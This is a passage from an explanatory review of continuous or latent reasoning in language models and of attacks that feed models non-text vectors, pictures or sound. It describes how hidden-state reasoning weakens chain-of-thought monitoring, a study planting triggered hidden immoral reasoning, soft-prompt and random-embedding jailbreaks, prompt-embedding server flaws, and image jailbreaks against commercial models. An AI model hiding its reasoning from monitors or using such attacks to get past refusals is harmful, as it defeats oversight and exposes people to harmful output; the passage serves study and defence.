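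Work from 2026 supports the same conclusion. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) mixes blended tokens with the correct ones only during fine-tuning. It also reports that replacing written reasoning with vectors lowers accuracy, and that the vectors decode to a narrow set of tokens. *Projected Autoregression* (Naparstek, 2026) has a model predict vectors, but rounds each one to a token before it becomes a fixed part of the context. Both kinds of system leave a chain of ordinary words that a monitor can read.

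### Feeding back a hidden state

A blended token always lies in the region that the token embeddings enclose. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) removed this limit with a method called Coconut, which feeds the model's hidden state back in as input. The hidden state is the vector that the last layer produces, before it is converted into probabilities. It has as many entries as an input embedding, but it doesn't have to be a blend of token embeddings.

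A model cannot use such inputs without training. When Zhang and colleagues fed QwQ-32B its own hidden states, it solved no problems and always ran to the length limit. They attribute this to the separate matrices that larger models usually have for reading and scoring tokens, which leave hidden states and embeddings in different spaces.

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 in stages. They started with examples that contained complete written reasoning, then replaced the first written step with one or two hidden states, then the first two steps, and so on. The model had to predict only the remaining text, so the hidden states did not have to encode the words they replaced. The table compares accuracy, in per cent, on school maths problems and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require planning.

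| Training | School maths | ProsQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Answers only | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Same stages, with filler tokens as the replacement | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Same stages, with nothing as the replacement | 21.6 | 95.5 |

Hao and colleagues attribute the ProsQA result to a parallel search. When they made the model return to words after one hidden state, it spread its probability over several possible next steps, and after two it had narrowed them down. However, the model did almost as well with filler tokens, which carry no such information, so most of the gain on ProsQA must come from the staged training. The hidden states made a clear difference in maths, where they did less well than written reasoning but used about a third as many tokens.

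### What a monitor can still read

A written chain of thought gives a person or a monitoring program a chance to notice, for example, that a model is planning to deceive its user. Even written reasoning is an imperfect record, because models sometimes rely on information they don't mention. All three methods make the reasoning harder to read, but the user's request and the final answer remain ordinary text, so filters on either can work as before.

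Mixture of Inputs leaves the least out of the written text, because the software still writes out every sampled token and omits only a small contribution from the alternatives.

With Soft Thinking, the operator can save the candidate tokens and their weights at each step, which is enough to reconstruct every input vector. Zhang and colleagues printed the most likely token from each step, and the resulting text showed the model's working in readable form. For 43 × 34, the model multiplied 43 by 4 and by 30 and added the results. The saved weights also showed that it had been split between multiplying by 4 first and multiplying by 30 first.

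Even a complete record of the weights does not fully reveal the model's reasoning. If two tokens are about equally likely at each of 20 steps, they form over a million possible sequences, and the weights do not show which of these, if any, influenced the answer. The findings of Wu and colleagues are reassuring, because a transcript of the most likely tokens leaves out little if current models mostly follow those tokens. But the transcript would leave out much more if a model really did pursue several lines of reasoning in parallel, as Soft Thinking intends.

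Hidden states come with no token weights, but an operator can apply the model's output layer to them and see which tokens score highest. Hao and colleagues found that the first hidden state in a maths problem often corresponded to possible intermediate results. These tokens may not capture everything in the vector. An optimised vector can carry hundreds of times as much information as a token. Hidden states from ordinary reasoning may hold much less, but they could still hold far more than the few words that decoding recovers.

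### Tests of monitoring and refusal

Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, points out that the original work on Coconut and on two related designs included no safety tests. Ramjee planted bad reasoning in a small Coconut-style model to see whether a monitor could find it. The model was a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on stories about social situations. One trigger token was paired with immoral reasoning and a moral answer. When a second trigger was also present, the answer was immoral too. With only the first trigger, 91.7% of the answers were moral, compared with 94.2% with no trigger, so someone who read only the answers would have noticed little difference.

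Ramjee then trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal values as input, to tell prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the answer trigger. Ramjee tested them on prompts with the reasoning trigger against prompts with no trigger. The probes were right 89.4% of the time from the first hidden state but only 58.3% from the sixth (guessing would give 50%). Ramjee infers that the model plans the misbehaviour early and then suppresses it. But the reasoning trigger separates the two groups in both training and testing, so the probes may have detected leftover traces of that token instead of immoral reasoning. A third trigger that changed nothing would have been a useful control.

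*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) directly compares written and hidden reasoning in versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers added a hint to each question, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably 1020, and fine-tuned the models to rely on such hints. A monitor had to detect when the hint had changed the answer.

In maths, written reasoning helped a monitor a lot. A model's answer contradicted the last step of its own working 79% of the time when it had used the hint, and 4% of the time when it had not. Decoding the hidden states into tokens helped the monitor about as much. In everyday question answering, written reasoning gave no advantage, because a model can justify almost any answer plausibly. The decoded hidden states were useless there, and one decoder began every step with the word "People". Probes on the answer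 did best in most cases, with either kind of reasoning.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the access to a model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written. Their results on unfamiliar questions are less encouraging. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score of the probe for written reasoning fell by 0.05 to 0.76 on a new question-answering set. The scores of the probes for the two hidden-state models fell by 0.17 and 0.25, one of them to 0.53.

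Fewer studies have tested refusal. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, studied looped models, which run the same layers several times for each token and so also reason without words. Random noise in the internal state undid a refusal in at most 4% of the safety answers, although stronger noise made refusals unreliable in some models. These results are about noise in looped models, so they don't show how a model behaves when it reasons in blended tokens.

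There appear to be no published tests of how Mixture of Inputs or Soft Thinking affects refusal or monitoring. Such tests would be easy to run because neither method changes the model's weights. Researchers could give the same model a standard set of harmful requests with and without blending and compare how often it refuses. They could also check whether a monitor catches as much when it reads the most likely tokens as when it reads ordinary reasoning.

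## Does safety training hold when the input is not text?

In refusal training, developers pair harmful text requests with refusals and adjust the weights until the model declines such requests. Every input is a sequence of valid embeddings, so training never tests how the model responds to an off-vocabulary vector. The model may well refuse harmful requests given as such vectors too, since models often treat a blend of two similar words much like the words themselves, but the training doesn't guarantee it.

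The toy vocabulary of *cat* (1, 1), *dog* (5, 1) and *fish* (1, 5) shows the gap. Suppose a request consists of one vector (a, b), with both coordinates between 1 and 5, and the model refuses it with probability

1 − (a − 1)(b − 1) / 16

The probability of refusal is 1 at all three tokens, so the model refuses every request anyone can type, and training has nothing left to correct. But halfway between *dog* and *fish*, at (3, 3), the probability is 0.75, and at (5, 5) it is 0. A second model that refuses at every point would score the same in training and in every test that uses text.

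*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that training has a finite number of examples, while the range of possible text prompts is practically unlimited. Vectors make the range of inputs much wider. Researchers who attack image classifiers usually limit how much they change a picture, because a person might notice. Schwinn and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that an attack on a model's input vectors needs no such limit. Defenders can also change these vectors freely, and *Test-Time Safety Alignment* proposes shifting a prompt's vectors at run time to make the replies safer.

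### Why an agreeable opening is enough

An attacker can often get a harmful answer by using a vector that makes the model open its reply with agreement, without encoding the whole answer in the vector. This works because refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) compared chat models with their base models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The chat and base versions assigned very different probabilities to the first few tokens of a harmful answer, but much more similar probabilities to the later ones. When Qi and colleagues started the base model's replies with "I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 69% to 16%, even though that model had not been trained to refuse. When they supplied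 the first tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

Qi and colleagues think this is partly due to the training examples. People rarely write examples that begin a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, so the model is trained on few of them.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason why training changes the opening of a refusal most. In simplified form, each training step pushes up the score of the correct next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.05, the push is 0.95. Once several words are in place, the next one may have a probability of 0.9, and the push is only 0.1. The proof assumes that the later probabilities are close to one, but in Llama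 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B they levelled off at around a half, so the real effect is probably weaker than in the theorem.

A model can fail to refuse a harmful request even when a probe of its internal values detects the harm. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests from the internal values at the end of the prompt, then forced replies to open with agreement. Refusals by Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 100% to 3%, but the probe still rated the requests as harmful. Kwon notes that the rating could not have changed, because those values depend only on the prompt, which comes before the forced opening.

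Kwon ran a more informative test on a base model without safety training. Blocking the early part of the reply from attending to the forced opening reduced the share of harmful content from 64% to 25%, while blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. An agreeable opening thus seems to work mostly through the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text the way it began. However, the probe result may not carry over to vector attacks, because attack vectors are part of the prompt and can change the values that the probe reads.

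Training can make refusals less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of the reply 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did. The method also made the models more resistant to forced openings.

### Trained vectors and unseen requests

Schwinn and colleagues first tried the idea in 2023 on Llama 2 7B Chat. Trained vectors made the model begin with the intended agreement for every request in a standard set, although some replies then repeated a phrase over and over. In the full study, *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) appended trained vectors to requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests with its own judge model. They trained the vectors only to make an agreeable opening likely.

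In one version, each request got its own vectors. The attack success rate was 100% on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B. It was also 100% on versions of Mistral and Llama 3 with a defence called circuit breaking, which had made them the hardest to attack, and in a run on the larger Llama 3 70B. On Llama 2, three automated attacks that search for text had success rates of 34.5% or less. A fourth text attack reached 100%, but it needs a template written by hand for each model.

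The other version was universal, meaning it used one set of vectors for all requests. Schwinn and colleagues trained these vectors on half of the HarmBench requests and tested them on the rest.

| Model | Success on unseen requests |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 91.6% |
| Mistral 7B with circuit breaking | 97.5% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking | 96.25% |

The universal version is the more important result, because the vectors could not have contained the answers. The training texts were only short openings and the test requests were new, so the model must have written the answers from what it had already learned.

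The quality of those answers is less certain. Schwinn and colleagues found lower perplexity with the attack than without it, meaning that the text was more predictable to a model. They take this as a sign that the attack does not harm the text. But repetitive text is also predictable, and repetition was the fault they had noticed in 2023. Replies from Llama 2 and Mistral scored significantly higher for toxicity on a separate classifier under attack, while Vicuna's scores did not change significantly.

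### What counts as a success

An attack success rate depends on the judging method and the number of replies judged. The preprint of *Soft Prompt Threats* counted a reply as harmful if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals. The published version used HarmBench's judge model instead, which was a clear improvement.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much the choice of judging method can matter. A jailbreak is any way of getting a model to do what it was trained to refuse. They ran eight text jailbreaks on three models with 50 requests and judged the results in three ways. The strict judge was a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was.

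| Jailbreak | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Strict judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation into a less common language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranked first under one judge and last under another. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the replies to translated requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

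The number of tries matters as much. Schwinn and colleagues usually checked the model's reply 20 times during the search and counted the request as broken if any check found a harmful reply. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If an attack works one time in five, 20 independent tries will produce at least one success 99% of the time. Tries during a search are not independent, but the effect still appears in the preprint. For one setting on Llama 2, the success rate was 68.5% when only the first reply with the intended opening counted, and 100% when any reply during the search counted.

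Schwinn and colleagues defend this way of counting by arguing that a model should not give a harmful answer even when asked repeatedly. That is reasonable for measuring risk, but it makes attacks hard to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken some published comparisons to a medical trial that measures two-year survival under one treatment and three-year survival under another. Nguyen and colleagues found that a rewording attack on Vicuna with up to 25 replies per request beat nested fiction with one reply by 32 percentage points. When both could use up to five, the rewording attack lost by 50 points, although the researchers had also changed how it searched.

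A model may give a harmful answer without any attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B the same 50 requests, unaltered, 100 times each. The strict judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, but none when the model answered each request only once. Any attack that uses many tries therefore needs to be compared with sending the unaltered requests many times.

None of these judges checks whether the answer is correct. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't either, and that an agreeable opening might lead the model to invent things. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) proposes a measure for this:

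jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy a jailbroken model loses compared with a model without refusals, counting only the questions the jailbroken model agrees to answer. If the model without refusals gets 80% of questions right and the jailbroken one gets 60%, the tax is 25%. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured the tax for 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless biology questions. More capable models had a lower tax, and Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort lost very little accuracy under nearly all the attacks.

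Trained vectors might harm a model's performance more than text attacks do, since the vectors that made Llama 3.1 8B recite a passage also left it worse at other tasks. But making a model agree to a request takes much less than making it recite a passage, so the damage could be far smaller. To find out, researchers could add a universal set of attack vectors to ordinary exam questions and count the correct answers.

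### Random changes, tried repeatedly

All of the vectors in *Soft Prompt Threats* came from a search. Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, found that repeatedly trying random changes to the input vectors, with no optimisation, was enough to get unsafe answers. Each of six open-weight models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, gave at least one unsafe answer to every one of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, another public collection.

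Three of these models were weak tests of the method because they often gave unsafe answers even to unaltered requests. Given 20 tries per request, Mistral 7B answered 99% of them unsafely at least once, SmolLM3-3B 97% and GLM-4-9B 56%. The rates were lower for Phi-4-mini (16%), Qwen2.5-1.5B (13%) and Llama 3.1 8B (8%). Llama 3.1 8B is the most convincing case, because random changes raised its rate to 100% with the same limit of 20 tries.

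On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the competing attacks had 20 tries per request, while some requests needed up to 160 random changes. Within 20 tries, random changes succeeded on 93% of the requests, slightly fewer than three of the competing attacks did. Dubey and colleagues report that extra tries did not help the other methods, which tended to produce the same kind of reply every time. If so, the unequal limits matter less, but random changes still needed more than 20 tries to reach 100%.

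The judging was fairly careful. Claude Opus 4.6 sorted the replies, and the researchers read every one that it had labelled unsafe. A partial answer, or a loop of repeated harmful text, counted as unsafe. Seven of the eight cases that they list in detail as broken only by random changes were requests for personalised medical or investment advice. (They also mention requests for harassment and for instructions for violence.)

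Dubey and colleagues also ran the trained-vector attack of Schwinn and colleagues, but it succeeded less often than the 100% reported in the original study. It drew harmful replies to 58% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B and 81% on average across the six models. On Mistral 7B it succeeded on 70% of requests, compared with 99% for asking normally, so the attack must have spoiled some replies that would otherwise have been harmful. The two studies used different requests, judges and ways of counting, so the comparison doesn't refute the original figure, but it suggests that the figure depends on how well the attacker runs the search.

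Earlier evidence on random noise was mixed. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) added noise to the values inside models rather than to their input, which raised the rate of harmful output by up to 27%. The exception was Qwen2.5 7B, which went straight from refusing to writing nonsense or nothing as the noise increased.

Shallow refusals may explain why random changes work at all. If a refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens of the response, a random change only has to alter those tokens while preserving enough of the request's meaning for the model to answer it. Most random changes will fail to do both, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one that succeeds. Dubey and colleagues did not test this explanation. A good first test would be to check whether random changes still work on models with deeper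 refusals.

### Why not just fine-tune the model?

Anyone with a model's weights could fine-tune away its refusals once and then type harmful requests as usual. Vector attacks may therefore add nothing to the risk of releasing the weights.

Strong evidence supports this objection. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six training steps. Dubey and colleagues tested two methods that disable the parts of a network responsible for refusals. The methods got past refusals on an average of 91% and 94% of requests.

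Schwinn and colleagues compared the two approaches on Llama 2. A universal set of vectors succeeded on 91.6% of unseen requests, and a fine-tuned model on 88.8%. The preprint reports 93.6% for the vectors, but it used different requests and judged success with the refusal-phrase test. The fine-tuning figure is 88.8% in both versions even though the requests and the judge changed, so the published comparison may not have tested both methods in the same way. The fine-tuning was also brief and used only 100 examples. The three-point gap is therefore weak evidence about which method is better.

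Schwinn and colleagues favor vector attacks mainly because they need fewer resources than fine-tuning. Their attack matched the fine-tuned model's success rate in fewer steps, with less memory and no examples of harmful answers. They give the memory figure only as "25%", which could mean a quarter of the memory or a quarter less. The saving matters little for a model of 7 billion parameters, since fine-tuning one also takes few resources. It might matter more for models so large that an attacker can barely run them.

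Unlike fine-tuning, feeding vectors to a model leaves its weights unchanged. Someone who checks the model file against the developer's original will find no difference, and the same running copy can serve ordinary users. This also makes vectors useful for diagnosis. When a fine-tuned model gives a harmful answer, the fine-tuning data may have taught it something, but if a universal set of vectors gets an answer to a request the vectors were never trained on, the original model was already able to write it. A developer can run this test before release to learn whether refusal training has removed an ability or only hidden it. Schwinn and colleagues used the same approach to test unlearning.

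A failed search doesn't show that the ability is gone, since a better search might find it, and even when a search succeeds, someone typing text may not be able to get the same answer. Rounding the attack vectors to the nearest tokens failed here too. But when Schwinn and colleagues asked the attacked Llama 2 to write jailbreak prompts in ordinary language, with 200 attempts for each unseen request, the success rate was 43.6%. Without the vectors, the model generally declined to write such prompts.

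The objection mostly holds for people who run an open-weight model on their own computers. They can already get around its refusals by fine-tuning, so vectors only give them another way to do it, and a developer who made refusals hold up against vectors would still have to deal with fine-tuning. The objection is weaker when someone else runs the model, because a customer who can send vectors to a server cannot change the weights on it.

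## Where can an outsider send vectors to a deployed model?

Text typed into a commercial chat service reaches the model as token embeddings, but a few server programs accept vectors in place of text. Many chat services also accept pictures and sound, which the software converts to vectors that generally match no token. Sending vectors directly gives a person more control, but far more people can send a picture.

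### Servers that accept prompt embeddings

Companies that run open-weight models usually put them behind a server program such as vLLM, which receives requests over a network and returns the model's replies. Two NVIDIA products can run models through vLLM: NIM, which packages a model with its server, and Dynamo, which spreads the work over many machines. All three accept prompt embeddings only if the operator starts the server with an option that allows them.

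| Server | Where it accepts vectors | If a request also contains text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| vLLM | Completions and chat endpoints | In a chat message, the model reads both in order |
| NIM | Completions endpoint | Not allowed |
| Dynamo | Completions endpoint | The vectors replace the text |

NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings*, the documentation page for NIM, says an operator can compute the vectors for a frequently used passage once and store them, or have a separate program convert users' text and pass on only the vectors. NVIDIA also promotes the feature as a way to keep sensitive text off the server. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* adds the use of vectors that another system, such as an image encoder or a search tool, has already produced.

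NVIDIA's list also includes using an embedding model built for a particular field. This can work only if someone has fitted that model's vectors to the language model's input space. Otherwise, its vector for *dog* might represent *fish* in that space, as in the toy example with swapped coordinates.

Older versions of vLLM accepted vectors only at the completions endpoint, which takes one continuous prompt. The sender has to supply everything the model needs in that prompt, including the operator's standing instructions and the markers that separate one speaker from another. The current version also accepts vectors at the chat endpoint, where the sender can place them before, between or after pieces of text in any message, and the server adds the markers. Schwinn and colleagues similarly placed trained vectors after a text request in their experiments.

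How much this matters depends on who can reach the server. Often only the operator's own application can, and its users type text as usual. Customers who can send vectors to an open-weight model could also run their own copy, so access to the server matters mainly if the model is too large for their hardware or the operator has connected it to private files or other tools. There seems to be no public count of servers with the option switched on.

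The vLLM documentation warns operators to enable prompt embeddings only for trusted users, because vectors of the wrong shape, for example with 4,000 coordinates instead of 4,096, may crash the program. The warning does not concern what the model might write.

Dynamo also leaves the option off by default, according to NVIDIA's *Reference Guide*. When the option is on, the software checks that the vectors have the right encoding, size and shape. The size limit of 10 megabytes leaves room for about 600 vectors of 4,096 coordinates, at 32 bits each. The introductory example in NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* page for Dynamo sends Llama 3.1 8B a prompt of ten vectors filled with random numbers, so off-vocabulary vectors are plainly acceptable input. (Going by the experiments on GPT-J, the reply is unlikely to be useful.)

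### CVE-2025-62164

Accepting vectors also exposed servers to an ordinary software flaw in how vLLM loaded the vectors that users submitted. The US government's National Vulnerability Database lists the flaw as *CVE-2025-62164*, in an entry dated 20 November 2025.

The vectors arrive as a packed table of numbers. A table can be stored in a compact "sparse" form, which lists only the nonzero entries and the row and column of each. If the table has ten rows, an entry for row 5,000 points to memory outside the table. PyTorch, the software library that vLLM used to load the numbers, did not check these positions by default. A malicious table could therefore make the server overwrite other parts of its memory, which would crash it and might let the sender run code on it.

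Omri Fainaro and Bary Levy of the AXION Security Research Team found the flaw. According to the full advisory, OSV's *GHSA-mrw7-hf4f-83pf* (2025), anyone with access to the interface could exploit it. It has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. In *CVE-2025-62164*, Red Hat says it rated the flaw "important" partly because an attacker needed no login, although its own score assumes the attacker has some basic access.

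It took vLLM's developers several attempts to fix the problem:

- **November 2025:** Version 0.11.1 switched prompt embeddings off by default.
- **January 2026:** A new advisory, OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), called this fix "not sufficient", because servers with the feature switched on were still vulnerable. Version 0.13.0 added the missing check.
- **June 2026:** The remaining flaw from January received its own entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026). The official analysis there rates it only as a way to make a server unavailable.
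- **August 2026:** NVD's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) describes a way around the check. The check was a single switch for the whole program, so when several sets of vectors arrived at once, the software could turn it off for one while still loading another. Version 0.26.0 fixed this.

The August flaw had a medium severity score of 6.3, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) listed no exploitation on the day of publication.

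A malicious table does its damage while the server is unpacking it, before the model runs and whatever its numbers represent, so these flaws are unrelated to how a language model responds to strange vectors. Fixing them doesn't stop vector attacks, because a vector that makes a model comply with a harmful request is a well-formed row of numbers. An operator who reads "trusted users" as a warning about crashes might install the latest version, open the feature to the public, and still be exposed to vector attacks on refusal training.

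### From pixels to input vectors

Pictures give outsiders a less direct way to supply vectors. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, describe the design that most open models of the time shared. A vision encoder, which is a network trained on pictures, turns the picture into a set of vectors. A second, usually much smaller network called a projection converts these to the length of the language model's token embeddings. The language model then receives

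[Emb(x₁), …, Emb(x_m), v₁, …, v_k, Emb(x_{m+1}), …, Emb(x_L)]

where the x's are the tokens of the text and v₁ to v_k are the vectors from the picture.

A small change to a pixel shifts these vectors slightly. Someone with the weights can backpropagate through the language model, the projection and the encoder to calculate how each pixel affects the probability of a chosen reply. They can then search for an image the same way they would search for a soft prompt, adjusting pixels instead of vector coordinates.

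In the toy example, suppose a picture has two pixels with brightness p and q between 0 and 1, and the encoder turns it into the vector (1 + 4p, 1 + 4q). A black picture gives (1, 1), which is *cat*. Lighting only the first pixel gives (5, 1), which is *dog*. A white picture gives (5, 5), which no blend of the three tokens can reach. At that point the toy model never refuses, even though it refused every text request. Computers usually store brightness in 256 steps, so the input isn't quite continuous, but that still allows 65,536 different two-pixel pictures, compared with only three tokens.

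Sending a picture still gives an outsider less control than sending vectors directly. Suppose an encoder cuts a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels into squares of 14 by 14 and makes one vector from each. The picture contains 150,528 adjustable numbers, but the 256 resulting vectors contain over a million if the language model uses 4,096 per vector, so most combinations of vectors don't correspond to any picture. Vectors from ordinary pictures also resemble those the model was trained on, unlike random vectors.

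### Pictures against open models

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues searched for pictures that would make a model begin its reply with chosen toxic words. The image versions of GPT-4 and Gemini were not yet public, so the researchers used three open systems: Mini GPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter. The attack worked every time. They also tried two existing text attacks on Vicuna, the language model inside Mini GPT-4 and LLaVA. The better one succeeded in at most 8% of cases, even when it could change 30 tokens.

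The test was crude because it counted any reply containing the toxic words as a success, including one in which Vicuna swore at the user, then said it was kidding and offered to help. How much the pictures had to change also varied between systems. Carlini and colleagues called LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the others, but their measurements show a difference of about three to five times.

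Carlini and colleagues also checked whether the text attacks failed because the models were safe or because the searches were weak. For GPT-2, they tried huge numbers of short texts to find ones that produced a rare word, then tested whether the text attacks could find any text with the same effect. A solution always existed, but the better attack found one in only 11% of cases, or 31% with ten times as many tokens. A failed text attack was therefore poor evidence of safety, and they predicted that better searches would break text-only models too.

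The person who makes the picture may not be the person using the model. Carlini and colleagues point out that an honest user might pass on material from an attacker, or an assistant that handles someone's email might open a picture from a stranger. The owner of a prompt-embedding server can restrict access to trusted users, but an assistant that reads the web will process pictures from anyone.

### Why the pictures stayed with one model

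An attacker who doesn't have a model's weights cannot calculate how an image's pixels affect the model's replies. Attackers usually find an attack on an open model instead and hope it transfers, meaning it also works on the model whose weights are hidden. This worked for text in 2023, when strings that researchers had found on open models also got past the refusals of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, expected pictures that jailbreak one model to work on others, and tested this on more than 40 open models. Their pictures always worked on the model they were made to attack but almost never on another, even if the two models had the same vision encoder or language model. A picture made to attack eight models at once worked on all eight but not on any other model.

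Pictures did transfer, at least partly, between near-copies of a model. Schaeffer and colleagues built models that started from identical parts and differed only in some extra training data. A picture made for one of them raised the others' scores for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was made for. A picture could even stop working on the model it was made for once that model was trained further. A picture made to attack eight close relatives of a model together usually worked almost as well on that model as on the eight. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that wider transfer was impossible.

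Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose an explanation, which extends the toy example with swapped coordinates. Suppose a network turns an input x into an internal vector φ(x) and then computes its output as w · φ(x), the sum of each coordinate times a weight. A second network stores the same internal vectors in rotated coordinates and adjusts its weights to match, so it gives the same output for every input. An attack on the input x affects both networks equally. But adding a vector δ to the internal values changes the two outputs by

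w · δ in the first network, and w · (Qδ) in the second

where Q is the rotation. If w and δ are both (1, 0), the first output rises by 1. If Q swaps the two coordinates, the second output doesn't change at all. With a random rotation in H dimensions, the average size of the effect on the second network is about √(2/(πH)) of the effect on the first, for the strongest attack of a given size. In 4,096 dimensions that is 1.2%, and half the time it goes in the wrong direction.

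Gupta and colleagues trained soft prompts to get harmful answers from eight models. The prompts mostly had no effect when moved to other models that use vectors of the same length. Text attacks transferred very unevenly between models that also accept images, with success rates from 0% to 100%.

Gupta and colleagues think that pictures behave like changes to internal values, because developers often attach a vision encoder to a finished language model. But every model receives the same pixels, so a picture is as much an input as text is, and altered pictures have long transferred between image classifiers. The theory fits better if transfer depends on how similarly two models convert a picture to vectors. Gupta and colleagues got image jailbreaks to transfer between models whose vectors after the projection were closely aligned. If so, hidden weights protect a model only as long as no open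 model converts pictures in a similar enough way.

### Where image attacks stand in 2026

In February 2026, Cui, Li and colleagues still described existing methods as transferring poorly between models (*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*). They blamed patterns that fit one model too closely. They reported strong transfer after making the search less specific, by requiring pictures to keep working when transformed and replies to match a target in meaning instead of word for word.

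By October, *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had reported results on commercial models. Its method starts with two pictures that both work as jailbreaks for the same request and finds a curved path of working pictures between them. In one test on Qwen3-VL-8B, all 21 pictures sampled from the curve worked, compared with 12 of 21 from the straight line between the same two pictures. Straight lines between Kuratov and colleagues' vectors for reciting a text had also failed.

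For models with hidden weights, Zhang and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict whether the target would refuse and whether its answer would be harmful. The classifiers learn from the target's replies, so the attacker needs no access to its internals. The table gives success rates averaged over 13 kinds of request. For the two commercial models, the baseline is an attack that writes the harmful request inside the picture.

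| Target | Weights | Success | Best comparison attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Known | 84% | 25% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Known | 86% | 28% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Known | 98% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 | Hidden | 42% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hidden | 47% | 20% |

Hiding a model's weights still roughly halves the success rate of image attacks, but it no longer prevents them. The averages combine very different requests, though. On GPT-5.6, the attack succeeded most often on privacy violations (61%), financial advice (60%) and legal opinions (56%), and an unwanted legal opinion is much less alarming than working malware. Results also varied widely between models: with known weights, requests for malware succeeded 100% of the time on Gemma and 10% on InternVL. A single model, GPT-6, judged all the replies.

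Making a commercial model misread a picture is easier than making it answer a harmful request. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered pictures so that models would describe a different scene, such as a market. They found the alterations using only three open vision encoders, without consulting the target models. Across ten commercial models, an average of 77.1% of the pictures succeeded, ranging from 62% for MiMo V2.5 to 86% for Grok 4.3. A picture succeeded if the model's description of it resembled the model's description of the intended scene, so these rates cannot be compared with jailbreak rates.

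The difference makes sense if transfer depends on encoders converting pictures into vectors in similar ways. Encoders trained on similar pictures and captions should represent a market in largely the same way, but a jailbreak also has to change how a particular language model responds to the picture. Nie and colleagues measured some of this similarity and found that the late layers of an open encoder arranged pictures much as another model's encoder did. In some cases, the match was closer at an earlier layer than at the final one.

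Misreading can itself be a safety problem when a model moderates images. Nie and colleagues altered pictures of violence, sexual content, illegal activity and shocking scenes, then asked models whether the pictures were unsafe. GPT-5.5 flagged 76.3% of the originals but only 9.1% of the altered versions. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. More reasoning did not reliably help. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 misdescribed 70% of the altered pictures with high reasoning effort and 64% with no reasoning. This is presumably because the model was reasoning about what it had already misread.

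### Sound and altered model files

Recordings enter a model much as pictures do. A recording is a list of numbers, often 16,000 or more per second, which an encoder converts to vectors. Carlini and colleagues predicted in 2023 that audio would open another route for attacks, and researchers have since developed several such attacks. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) describes one that targets only the encoder, and *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) describes one that changes the audio in ways listeners don't notice.

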